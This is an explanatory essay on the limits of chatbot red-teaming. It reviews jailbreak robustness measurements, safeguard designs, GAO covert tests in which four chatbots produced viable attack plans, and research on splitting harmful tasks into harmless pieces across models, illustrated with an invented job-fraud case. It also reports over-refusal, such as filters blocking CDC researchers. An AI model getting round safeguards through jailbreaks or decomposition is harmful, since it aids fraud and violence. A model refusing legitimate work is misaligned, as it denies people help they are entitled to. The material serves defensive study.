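# Whether safety red-teaming of frontier chatbots protects against misuse of their composed outputs

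## What does red-teaming a chatbot test, and what is a composed output?

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary who tries to make it fail or do harm. Chatbot companies do this before a release to learn whether someone could get dangerous help from the model and to close the gaps that testers find. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, describes four steps. The organiser first picks a team and decides which harm to look for. The team then writes prompts meant to produce that harm and enters them into the model. Next, someone checks the answers to see which attacks worked. Finally, the company acts on the results, for instance by adding a filter. A benchmark gives every model the same fixed list of prompts, whereas red-teamers change their prompts as they go to target whatever seems weak.

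Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, date the formal use of the term "red team" to the 1960s, when the US military had a red team play the Soviet Union against a blue team playing the United States. Computer-security specialists adopted the term for exercises in which they map a system's weak points as an attacker would. AI companies then took it from them, but use it loosely. Feffer and colleagues looked at six exercises, on models such as GPT-4, Claude and Bing Chat, and found no shared view of what an exercise should cover or what would count as success. Security testers look for ways into a system, while safety testers, according to a beginners' guide from the publication Indicator, check whether a working product can help with a scam, a fake nude or a disinformation campaign.

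### Attackers, failures and scores

The attackers may be experts in a field such as national security or medicine, crowdworkers, visitors to a live event, or other language models. The choice of attackers affects which failures they find. Feffer and colleagues report that crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to areas where the model failed easily, and may have left harder areas untested.

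OpenAI used both experts and automated attacks to red-team GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026 as its most capable model to date. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published alongside the model, describes how attacking models, including one called GPT-Red, searched for weaknesses. One measured part of that search took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the model under attack. Four private red-teaming firms also tested the safeguards and, unlike ordinary users, could see which layer of the defences had stopped an attempt.

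What counts as a failure depends on the threat model, which describes who might misuse the system, how, and with what consequences. A researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compares this with testing a bank vault. A bank worried about burglars gives its red team lockpicks, while a bank worried about people talking their way in gives it personnel files. If the vault withstands the lockpicks, that is little evidence that the staff would resist being deceived.

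For a chatbot, the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers usually follows the developer's usage policy. Much of the effort goes into jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or arranging a request so that the model answers when it was trained to refuse. In its multi-turn tests, OpenAI grades an answer by whether it could meaningfully help with the harmful request. When an outside firm reports a jailbreak, OpenAI checks how much prohibited help it unlocks and then how capable the model remains, since a jailbreak that badly degrades the model's answers is little use to an attacker.

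Red-teaming results are usually reported as an attack success rate, the share of attempts on which the system fails. OpenAI instead reports the share that the model withstands. The result depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The multi-turn test allows *n* attempts and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a probability of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so this figure only gives a sense of scale.

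Another model often does the grading. The CSET researcher reviewed 18 tools that run such tests and found that over half use AI graders, none has built-in support for human graders, and none discusses in its documentation how reliable the AI grades are.

### From findings to safeguards

Developers respond to a successful attack with a combination of refusal training, filters and account rules. In refusal training, they train the model on similar attacks until it declines them. Filters inspect what goes into the model and what comes out. OpenAI says that on GPT-6 Astra, a fast classifier picks out messages that touch on biological, chemical or cyber risks and passes them to a slower model, which reasons about the content and can block the reply. Under the account rules, a user whose account crosses the monitors' thresholds may get closer review, a more cautious version of the model, a suspension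 or a ban, while vetted researchers can apply for fewer restrictions.

Testing then resumes, because a fix can weaken from one version to the next, so OpenAI replays old jailbreaks against new models. When resistance to jailbreaks declined in GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, the company moved the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI with reporting the decline plainly but regards the repair as partial.

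A guarded model is a capable model that refuses harmful requests. An unguarded model, which does not refuse them, is usually weaker and is often an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and alter until it stops refusing. But a model's safeguards are separate from its ability. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Claude Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations with a legitimate use in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos.

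### An answer, a product, a chain of use

A tester can judge whether a single reply was safe given the request, or judge a product, meaning the model together with its filters, standing instructions, tools and account rules. Both are model-level testing, because they judge one model by its responses to the testers' requests. Workflow-level testing judges the final result of a chain of use, in which a person works with several models, ordinary software and perhaps other people.

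A model can respond very differently from the product built on it. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, tested one model under several configurations. With OpenAI's biology filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests in one high-risk benchmark, but it refused all of them with full production safeguards on. Testing only the finished product would have missed this gap. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that benchmark even with the filters off. The fix was worthwhile because an attacker may get around a filter and a trusted customer may have it switched off. Anthropic saw a smaller difference with Claude Mythos 5.1, which handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the company adds safety instructions to the conversation.

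Recent cards from both companies mostly report on answers, with some results for products. With GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI ran its main safety benchmarks, built from difficult real conversations, and the standard jailbreak tests on the model without the surrounding safeguards, but the automated search for cyber and biological jailbreaks tested the model and its safeguards together. A few tests cover more than a single message. Some use conversations about self-harm and violence in which the harmful intent is clear only from the whole exchange, and the tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) grade the actions as well as the final reply.

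The card discusses composition where it describes cyber threats. OpenAI warns that someone may produce something harmful by combining steps that its rules allow individually, spread over several sessions, accounts or tools. It therefore assesses risk at the level of operations and campaigns. But the scores it reports for its misuse safeguards are refusal rates, monitor performance and jailbreak results for one model. None of them measures how often people reach a harmful result by combining permitted steps.

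One of Anthropic's tests goes further and judges a whole operation instead of a single reply. In testing for the *System Card* (2026) of Claude Opus 5.5, the company scored how well a version with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. But one model still carries out the operation, and the score measures what that model can do when it does not refuse. It does not measure how much someone could piece together from the answers of the version with safeguards.

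### Composed outputs

A composed output is a result assembled from several outputs, each of which may be harmless on its own. Often a user plans this by splitting a task into smaller requests and combining the answers, which researchers call decomposition.

Take an invented case. A man wants a remote bookkeeping job under a name and a career that are not his, so that he can reach the employer's payroll. He needs a cover letter, a portrait for his profile, answers to the likely interview questions, and an email to the recruiter in a language he does not write. A tester would examine each output alone:

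| Output | What the tester sees | What the tester does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letter | A competent letter from a bookkeeper with eight years' experience | The eight years never happened |
| Portrait | A friendly face that belongs to nobody | It will stand for a named applicant |
| Interview answers | Preparation of the sort a careers adviser gives | The speaker will recite them about an invented career |
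| Translated email | A polite question about the start date | The sender does not exist |

All four would pass, and reasonably so, because honest applicants ask for the same things. Developers also measure over-refusal, the rate at which a model turns away legitimate requests, so a refusal here would count against the model. The deceit depends on how the four pieces connect and on facts about the man, and no single output contains either. A guarded model might well have refused if he had announced his plan, but he has no reason to do so.

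He can put the pieces together in several ways. The simplest is to ask one chatbot for the letter on Monday, the interview answers on Tuesday and the translation on Wednesday. The chatbot's provider then holds all the text, but would have to look at the three conversations together to notice anything.

He can also split the requests among several models, using an image generator for the portrait, a translation service for the email and a chatbot for the rest, so that no single company receives them all. This also lets him mix guarded and unguarded models. If the guarded chatbot refuses to forge a reference from a real firm, a weaker open-weight model can write that page, while the guarded model does the work that takes more skill.

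A slower route is to train another model on the outputs. Suppose he collects several hundred of the chatbot's good interview answers and trains a small open-weight model on them until it produces answers of similar quality by itself. He then no longer needs the chatbot, so its filters and account rules no longer affect him.

Finally, he can combine the outputs with ordinary tools, platforms and human labour. He sends the letter through a job site, puts the portrait on a networking profile, and has an accomplice who speaks well take the video call. Several of the steps that turn harmless text into fraud then involve no AI company. These routes overlap in practice, because he needs the job site even if he uses only one chatbot.

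### What a passed test leaves open

If testers ask a model for a harmful result in every way they can think of and never get it, they have good evidence that the model does not complete the harmful task by itself. They still don't know whether it helps someone else complete the task. That depends on uplift, which is how much better a person or a weaker model does at a harmful task with the model's help than without it.

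The two quantities are easy to tell apart when written down. Let *M* be the model and *W* everything else the person has, including other models, search engines, software and accomplices. A refusal test estimates

$$P(M \text{ gives the harmful result} \mid \text{someone asks } M \text{ for it})$$

while uplift, measured as a change in the chance of success, is

$$P(\text{success} \mid W \text{ and } M) - P(\text{success} \mid W).$$

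A model can score zero on the refusal test and still provide large uplift, because the person in the chain never asks for the harmful result. Conversely, a jailbroken model adds little if *W* was already enough.

Feffer and colleagues want every organiser to answer, among other questions, whether the red team's resources realistically mirror the adversary's. They don't if the team has one chatbot and a list of forbidden requests, and the adversary is the false bookkeeper. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that he would get such a job in 2% of his attempts using *W* alone, and in 10% if he also used the chatbot's letter and interview answers. The chatbot's uplift would then be eight percentage points, and it could still refuse every open request for help with fraud.

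## How well do safeguards hold when someone asks for harm directly?

Most red-teaming deals with people who ask a chatbot for something forbidden, which the false bookkeeper never does. It has achieved a good deal against them. Some of the clearest measurements are in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published in December 2025 after two years of testing. The institute's testers look for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across a range of harmful requests, and record how long an expert takes to find one.

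The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, after which the model answered questions about biological misuse. On the later system, this took more than seven hours and required a new attack, roughly forty times the effort. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. It attributes the progress to better refusal training, real-time monitoring of conversations, and more work by the companies to find universal jailbreaks and close them quickly. Because the institute doesn't name the systems, part of the gap may reflect differences between two companies rather than progress over time.

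The testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, and the answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Protection also varied a great deal by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team, put the effort needed to break safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models did not resist better either, with capability accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness across the models in one public contest (R² = 0.097). Robustness seems to depend on how much work a company puts into its defences and where it directs that work.

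The newest results concern hacking. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in spring 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version held. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, also reports six hours for what appears to be the same test.

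According to Penligent, a security vendor that summarised OpenAI's system card, the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks it learned of, but the institute expected more red-teaming to find similar ones.

Protection may well have spread beyond biology, since finding a jailbreak took six hours for hacking in 2026, compared with 10 minutes for most non-biological subjects in 2025. But the figures come from different models and different requests, so they don't establish a trend. They also measure only the time needed to find a jailbreak. Once someone has found a universal one, anyone who gets a copy can use it with almost no effort until the company blocks it, so how quickly the company does that matters about as much as how long the jailbreak took to find.

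### Filters trained on a written list

The UK AI Security Institute credits defences including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues (2025) describe in a paper of that name. Anthropic builds these filters in stages from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content that users may and may not get.

First, a language model turns each entry into many example requests and replies. It also generates examples of permitted content, especially content close to the forbidden kind, so that the filter learns to tell the two apart. The developers then create more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They train two classifiers on the collection, one that checks what the user sends and one that checks the chatbot's reply as it is written and can stop it partway. If a new danger comes up, the company can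 edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks to learn from.

In an estimated 3,000 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak that drew detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions from a model protected by an early version of Anthropic's filters. But that version refused too many harmless requests to be usable, so Anthropic built a second one and tested it on 10,000 machine-written attacks. The filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025, and four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

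Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that needs less compute. A light filter screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a heavier one, which evaluates the reply together with the conversation that led to it. Attackers had exploited the older output filter because it evaluated replies in isolation. The new system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours. Anthropic made these measurements itself, but they are consistent with the outside testers' finding that safeguards against biological misuse have become much harder to bypass.

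Even a refusal rate of 0.05% has a price, because attackers are so rare. Suppose, with an invented base rate, that 10 conversations in every million come from someone seeking help with a weapon, and that the filter stops all 10. If it also stops 0.05% of the others, it blocks

$$0.0005 \times 999{,}990 \approx 500$$

honest conversations, or about 50 for each attacker. At 0.38% the figure would be about 3,800. The people it blocks are also not a random sample of users, since those who work near the forbidden subjects run into the filter most. The Next Web reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A company can make the filter stricter, but people like these pay for much of the extra strictness.

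### The same attack on different models

A determined person blocked by one chatbot's filter can try another company's chatbot. To measure how much that helps, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). It broke known jailbreaks into their components, used software to recombine them into a large range of attacks, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models under identical conditions. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. It then worked out how much an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

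An attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every field tested cost $58, and one for hacking alone cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards cost less than $300. The software found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, which is over 200 times the $58 for Grok 4.5.

GPT-5.6 thus appears to have failed the British institute's tests and passed FAR.AI's. These results are compatible because the institute's experts invent attacks and adapt them to each model, while FAR.AI recombines techniques already in circulation. OpenAI also blocked the attacks the institute reported before releasing the model, and FAR.AI held some of its own attacks back. FAR.AI calls its ranking a floor and says that attackers with real expertise would find far more ways in. Its result does show that a company can stop low-effort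 attackers if it works at it, since two companies had done so with defences that FAR.AI says are publicly described. This is the best evidence that testing and repairing one model at a time is worthwhile.

Other tests with cruder methods show the same spread. The Next Web reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco tried to get information about biological weapons out of 15 models by gradually steering the conversation, and succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, depending on the model.

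In late 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots by posing as 13-year-old boys who were planning violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight were willing to help. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time. Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every exchange, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, so the expert's seven hours are irrelevant to products like these.

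FAR.AI concludes that the field's security depends on the weakest capable models an attacker can reach. That seems right for an attacker who wants one complete answer and doesn't care which model it comes from. If every company met the standard of the best two, that attacker would have to fall back on open-weight models, whose safeguards no company can enforce after release.

### What the big competitions test

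Public contests supply by far the largest numbers in this field. The most quoted figure, 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, comes from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025), which reports a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with the British institute. Participants tried to make AI agents break the rules of 44 realistic deployments, for example by opening restricted data or making unauthorized payments. More than 60,000 attacks, about 3.3%, succeeded.

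That percentage is little reassurance to defenders, since attackers can keep trying. Zou and colleagues found that nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a later contest on the same platform, in which 464 participants made 67,634 submissions against 13 models and 8,648 (12.8%) succeeded. The tasks, the models and the counting all differ from those of the earlier contest, so the higher rate doesn't mean that agents have become weaker. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan now repeats this contest regularly, with rounds up to August 2026 and the major developers as partners.

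In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider targets an agent's user by hiding instructions in material the agent will read while working for that user. Strangers can't easily hijack a model that resists this well, but its own user may still misuse it. So most of the successful attacks in the later contest are only loosely relevant to misuse, even though the totals are impressive.

### The GAO's covert tests

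In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested misuse by a user more directly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which became public in November, covers the four most used platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Experts helped GAO choose two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electricity grid, and GAO randomly assigned each platform to one. The companies did not know about the tests.

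Each platform produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. Each one also refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but GAO got past these safeguards every time with common techniques. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who judged them viable. The experts included the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

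The result is serious, but it comes from only four tests. *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the caveats. GAO ran one scenario per platform, didn't test every step, and found some details wrong. By "viable" it meant that a person could probably carry out the actions. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, said the tests were not a statistically significant sample. If the real chance of success were only 47%, four independent attempts would still all succeed about 5% of the time. Even that rate would be worrying for requests about bombs, but the sample is too small to rank the companies, and GAO has not disclosed which platform produced which plan.

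GAO's published summary also describes no comparison group, such as people planning the same attacks with a search engine or without any help. GAO writes that the information "wasn't new" and that the platforms assembled it within hours "rather than weeks or months", but it gives no measurement to support the estimate of weeks or months. It is therefore unclear whether such plans add to what an attacker could already do.

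All four companies replied that they had since improved their products. OpenAI and Google pointed out that GAO had tested older versions of their models. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of Claude, and told GAO that it designs its safeguards assuming that any single one can fail. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Anthropic also objected to the comparison between models.

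The claim of improvement is plausible for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose later models withstood FAR.AI's attacks in July. It is less plausible for the makers of Grok and Gemini, because FAR.AI got past their models' safeguards for less than $300 in the same test.

FedScoop reports that one company's representatives had reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and classified a third of the results as benign answers, a third as refusals, and a third as redirections towards something less harmful. Walsh took this as the company showing off its safeguards, and replied that GAO had got what it was after anyway.

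But the three thirds add up to the whole, which leaves no share for harmful answers. Either a few harmful replies were lost in rounding, or at least part of the plan came from replies the company had counted as harmless. GAO's account of bypassed safeguards makes the first explanation more likely, but the second, which would be a different kind of failure, can't be excluded.

### A beaten safeguard and a safeguard that works

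A jailbreak gets past a safeguard that should have blocked the answer. Testing one model at a time works well for this kind of failure, because it gives the company a transcript of the harmful reply to use in repairing the safeguard. Such repairs produced the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours, and more of them would probably bring the weaker products up to the level of the stronger ones.

A safeguard can also work exactly as designed and still miss harm it wasn't designed to stop. The bookkeeper's requests are not on the written list, so even a filter that stopped every listed item and nothing else would let them through, and making the filter more accurate can't change that.

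None of the figures for jailbreaks measure this second failure. If the expert had needed seven hundred hours instead of seven, or FAR.AI $1 million instead of $14,000, the bookkeeper would still get his letter as easily as before. In one benchmark of split requests, for instance, GPT-5 seldom answers the harmful questions outright, but this doesn't show what someone could assemble from its answers to the parts. Stronger refusals may even lead some attackers to split their requests, because splitting would then take less effort than asking directly.

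The two failures also leave different evidence for the people who have to fix them. A jailbreak produces a reply that the model should not have given, but after the bookkeeper has reached the payroll, the provider could search all his conversations and find only replies that it would give again.

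## Why can answers that are each harmless add up to harm?

The bookkeeper's provider finds nothing wrong in its replies because the harm depends on facts about him that the model never had. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue more generally that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying who is using it and in what setting. An adversary can give the model a task but withhold the circumstances that make it harmful, and no training lets a model account for information it doesn't have.

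Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email may remind someone of an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment, as countless honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which the person requesting the email doesn't need to show the model. They conclude that the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. Similarly, they argue that even if a model never wrote anything false, a propagandist could have it summarise true news stories and then add misleading context.

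Narayanan and Kapoor allow for some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model needs no context to refuse to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that the model can't determine whether the subject consented. A company can still refuse to make any nude images, because this inconveniences ordinary users far less than refusing to write any emails would.

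Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider red-teaming and refusal training useful, so the two positions differ mainly in emphasis, and the right emphasis depends on the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of never assisting a bioterrorist. They are probably right that certainty would require this, but a filter that blocks a narrow list of topics can still withhold some of the help most useful to a bioterrorist while leaving most of biology open.

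### From permitted pieces to a forbidden whole

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) formalize the problem. They use "censorship" to mean any method a provider uses to restrict a model's inputs or outputs. Let $P$ be the set of texts the provider permits. A filter is a function $f$ that leaves every text in $P$ unchanged, so $f(x) = x$, and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal.

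The filter checks one text at a time. Suppose a forbidden text $w$ consists of permitted pieces $e_1, \dots, e_n$ arranged according to some structure $S$, so that $w = S(e_1, \dots, e_n)$. A user who knows $S$ can request the pieces in separate conversations and assemble them. Every piece passes the filter, and $w$ never goes through it, so stricter rules about $w$ would not stop this.

Glukhov and colleagues illustrate this with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each of its functions can be benign on its own. They credit Isaac Asimov with an earlier version of the idea. He described a loophole in his fictional laws of robotics that let several robots together poison a human through actions that each seemed innocent.

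Every text can be broken down into harmless pieces, ultimately into letters, so the provider can't forbid all the pieces. But as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who can put a forbidden text together from single letters must already know the text, so they have learned nothing from the model. Permitted pieces are dangerous only if they contain something the user lacked and he can find out how they fit together more easily than he could produce the whole. The bookkeeper meets both conditions, because he knows what a job application consists of but can't write a convincing one in the recruiter's language.

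The same paper has two results about single replies that are more dramatic but matter less here. One applies Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can tell from a program's text whether its behaviour falls into a forbidden class, though strictly the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. The other assumes that a user can share any secret code with the model and that the model can write in it flawlessly. Any reply might then encode a forbidden one, so a consistent filter must permit everything or nothing. Both results describe the worst case, and a filter could still stop nearly everyone in practice.

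Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the point about combination for any system built from parts. Suppose a forbidden capability $f$ requires two others, $u_1$ and $u_2$, at the same time. Write $\text{cl}(A)$ for everything an agent can eventually reach if it starts with the capabilities in $A$. Then

$$f \notin \text{cl}(\{u_1\}), \qquad f \notin \text{cl}(\{u_2\}), \qquad f \in \text{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}).$$

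Two agents that each pass a safety check can therefore fail it when combined. Spera, who works at a software company, calls the counterexample intentionally minimal and notes that security specialists have studied dangerous combinations of privileges for decades. The proof shows that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole, but it can't show how often safe parts combine into an unsafe one. Spera also examined 900 runs from public benchmarks in which models used several tools, and 42.6% of them included steps that needed more than one earlier result at once. This structure is therefore common in ordinary work, whether or not the result is harmful.

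### Measuring what the answers reveal together

A filter either allows or blocks an answer, but a set of answers can be more or less helpful. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes two kinds of adversary. A security adversary, such as someone using a jailbreak, tries to get a particular forbidden reply and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary tries to learn something forbidden and values each reply by how much it helps.

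To measure that help, they use multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. A weaker model plays the adversary. It assigns a probability $p_0$ to the correct answer before it questions the stronger model, and $p_1$ afterwards. They define the impermissible information leakage as

$$\text{IIL} = p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

The logarithm measures how far the adversary's belief has moved, and the factor $p_1$ gives more weight to cases where the adversary ends up confident. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the leakage is about 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second. If the adversary already knew the answer, $p_1$ equals $p_0$ and the leakage is zero. Unlike a refusal rate, the measure therefore accounts for what the adversary already knew. In the paper's experiments, splitting the questions extracted more information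 by this measure than a standard jailbreak did.

Suppose a provider can guarantee that one answer leaks no more than $\varepsilon$ on average, whatever the adversary asks and already believes. For $k$ questions in separate conversations, Glukhov and colleagues prove that the total leakage $L_k$ satisfies

$$L_k \le k\varepsilon + D,$$

where $D$ measures how strongly the answers depend on one another once the fact the adversary wants is held fixed. If they don't, $D$ is zero, and a hundred answers leak at most a hundred times the limit for one.

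An invented example shows why $D$ matters. Suppose a lock has a one-digit code, 7. One reply contains a random digit, 4, and another contains 3, the number that must be added to 4 to reach the code (with 0 following 9). Either digit alone is compatible with all ten codes, so a provider that certified each reply separately would be right about both. Together, the two digits reveal the code. Here $\varepsilon$ is zero and the entire leak is in $D$.

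The paper also describes a filter that could keep the guarantee. It returns the model's real reply with probability $t$ and an empty one otherwise, where $t$ is $\varepsilon$ divided by the most that any single reply could leak. If $D$ is zero and the provider wants a hundred questions to leak no more in total than one worst-case reply would, $t$ is 1/100. Honest users whose questions go through this filter then also get a real reply only one time in a hundred.

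No company would sell such a product. The extreme figure comes from demanding a guarantee against the worst possible question from the worst possible person, and a provider that accepts some risk can do much better. But Glukhov and colleagues also prove more generally that, under any filter that keeps the guarantee, users seeking something close to the forbidden knowledge can learn little more than the leakage limit allows.

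Privacy researchers met the same problem earlier. Organisations used to remove names from personal data and consider it anonymous, until researchers identified people from combinations of the remaining details. Differential privacy is a mathematical response that adds noise so that no one person's data changes a published result much. The problem is harder for chatbots, because a database's owner can count every query against a single limit, but a chatbot company can't count the questions its user puts to other companies.

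### An adversary with several models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, allow for exactly that. Their adversary has a set of models $\mathcal{M}$, each of which turns a prompt $x$ into an output $o = m(x)$. A condition $r$ defines success, with $r(o) = 1$ if the output is the harmful one the adversary wants and 0 if not. At turn $n$ the adversary looks at the transcript $\tau$, which records every model, prompt and output so far, and chooses the next prompt and model:

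$$a(\mathcal{M}, \tau, r) = (x_n, m_n).$$

The adversary wins as soon as an output meets the condition, and loses if none does within $N$ turns. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains a single model, this is the misuse that ordinary red-teaming tests for. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains a guarded and an unguarded model, the parts of the task no longer all have to be harmless, because the adversary can give the hard, harmless parts to the guarded model and the easy, harmful parts to the unguarded one.

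The definition is meaningful only if the adversary is limited in some way. Otherwise, a person who can already write a malicious program could ask any chatbot to copy it out, and the copy would count as a win for the adversary even though the chatbot contributed nothing. Jones and colleagues name two situations where the adversary is limited. One is automated misuse, where a person has to fix one strategy in advance and can't step in to do the difficult parts. The other is when models are so capable that no human could produce the output alone.

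In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) limit the attacker's knowledge by having a weak model both split the task and assemble the strong model's answers. Any knowledge the weak model lacks must then come from the strong one. The experiment isolates the strong model's contribution well, but a weak model is a poor substitute for a skilled criminal.

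The bookkeeper fits neither of Jones and colleagues' situations. He works by hand, and plenty of people could write his letter. He is limited by his own skill and time, so the guarded model's contribution is its uplift. The condition $r$ would also have to change, because it applies to a single output and none of his is harmful. The new condition would be whether he gets the job, which is easy to write down but much harder to test, since it also depends on the recruiter and the accomplice who takes the video call.

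### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. A task has four hard but harmless parts and one easy but harmful part. The guarded model does each hard part correctly 90% of the time, but refuses the harmful part and the task as a whole. The unguarded model does each hard part correctly 30% of the time and the harmful part 90% of the time. Assume success on each part is independent of success on the others, and the task succeeds only if all five parts do.

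The guarded model alone never succeeds. For the unguarded model alone and for the two together, the chances are

$$0.3^4 \times 0.9 \approx 0.7\%$$

$$0.9^4 \times 0.9 \approx 59\%.$$

The guarded model is three times as reliable on each hard part, which multiplies the chance of success over four parts by $3^4 = 81$. Its uplift is 58 percentage points, even though it refused everything it was meant to refuse. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

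| Assumption | Unguarded model alone | Both models | Uplift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.7% | 59% | 58 |
| A model that manages one hard part manages all four | 27% | 81% | 54 |
| The unguarded model does each hard part 80% of the time | 37% | 59% | 22 |
| The person notices failures and gets ten tries at each part | 89% | nearly 100% | 11 |
| Four joins between the parts each work 80% of the time | 0.3% | 24% | 24 |
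| The guarded model refuses one of the hard parts | 0.7% | 20% | 19 |

Independence matters less than one might expect. Without it the ratio falls from 81 to 3, but the uplift hardly changes.

Retries matter much more, because someone who can recognise a bad answer and ask again will eventually get good ones from the unguarded model, so the guarded model adds little. The guarded model helps most when mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot. The bookkeeper, for example, can't tell whether an email in a language he doesn't know sounds natural.

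The uplift also shrinks as unguarded models improve, and in some fields the gap may already be small. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on work with software vulnerabilities. The three open-weight models completed more of the checked tasks than any closed model, partly because they were capable and partly because the closed models refused so often.

### Is it that easy to split a task?

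In the example, someone has already divided the task into suitable parts. This is often the difficult step, because a person who doesn't know how a thing is made may not know what to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues conceded this in 2023, but added that a user might sometimes learn the task's structure from the model itself.

A model can also do the splitting. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 253 harmful tasks involving databases, file storage and other office software. It divided each task into six parts on average, using only the task and a description of the computer system. Other models refused far less often when given the parts separately than when given the whole task. The need for skill is therefore weak protection when the entire task takes place on a computer. It probably protects better where the work involves materials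 and equipment, since a list of subtasks doesn't supply the practical experience to carry them out.

Some tasks may have no harmless parts, or too few to be useful. Kothamasu and colleagues point out that older collections of harmful tasks include some that don't split cleanly, because the parts still reveal the intent or because no real adversary would work that way. They therefore built tasks that were harmful as a whole, required several dependent steps, and were too difficult for a weak unguarded model to complete as a whole, but whose parts were each harmless in isolation.

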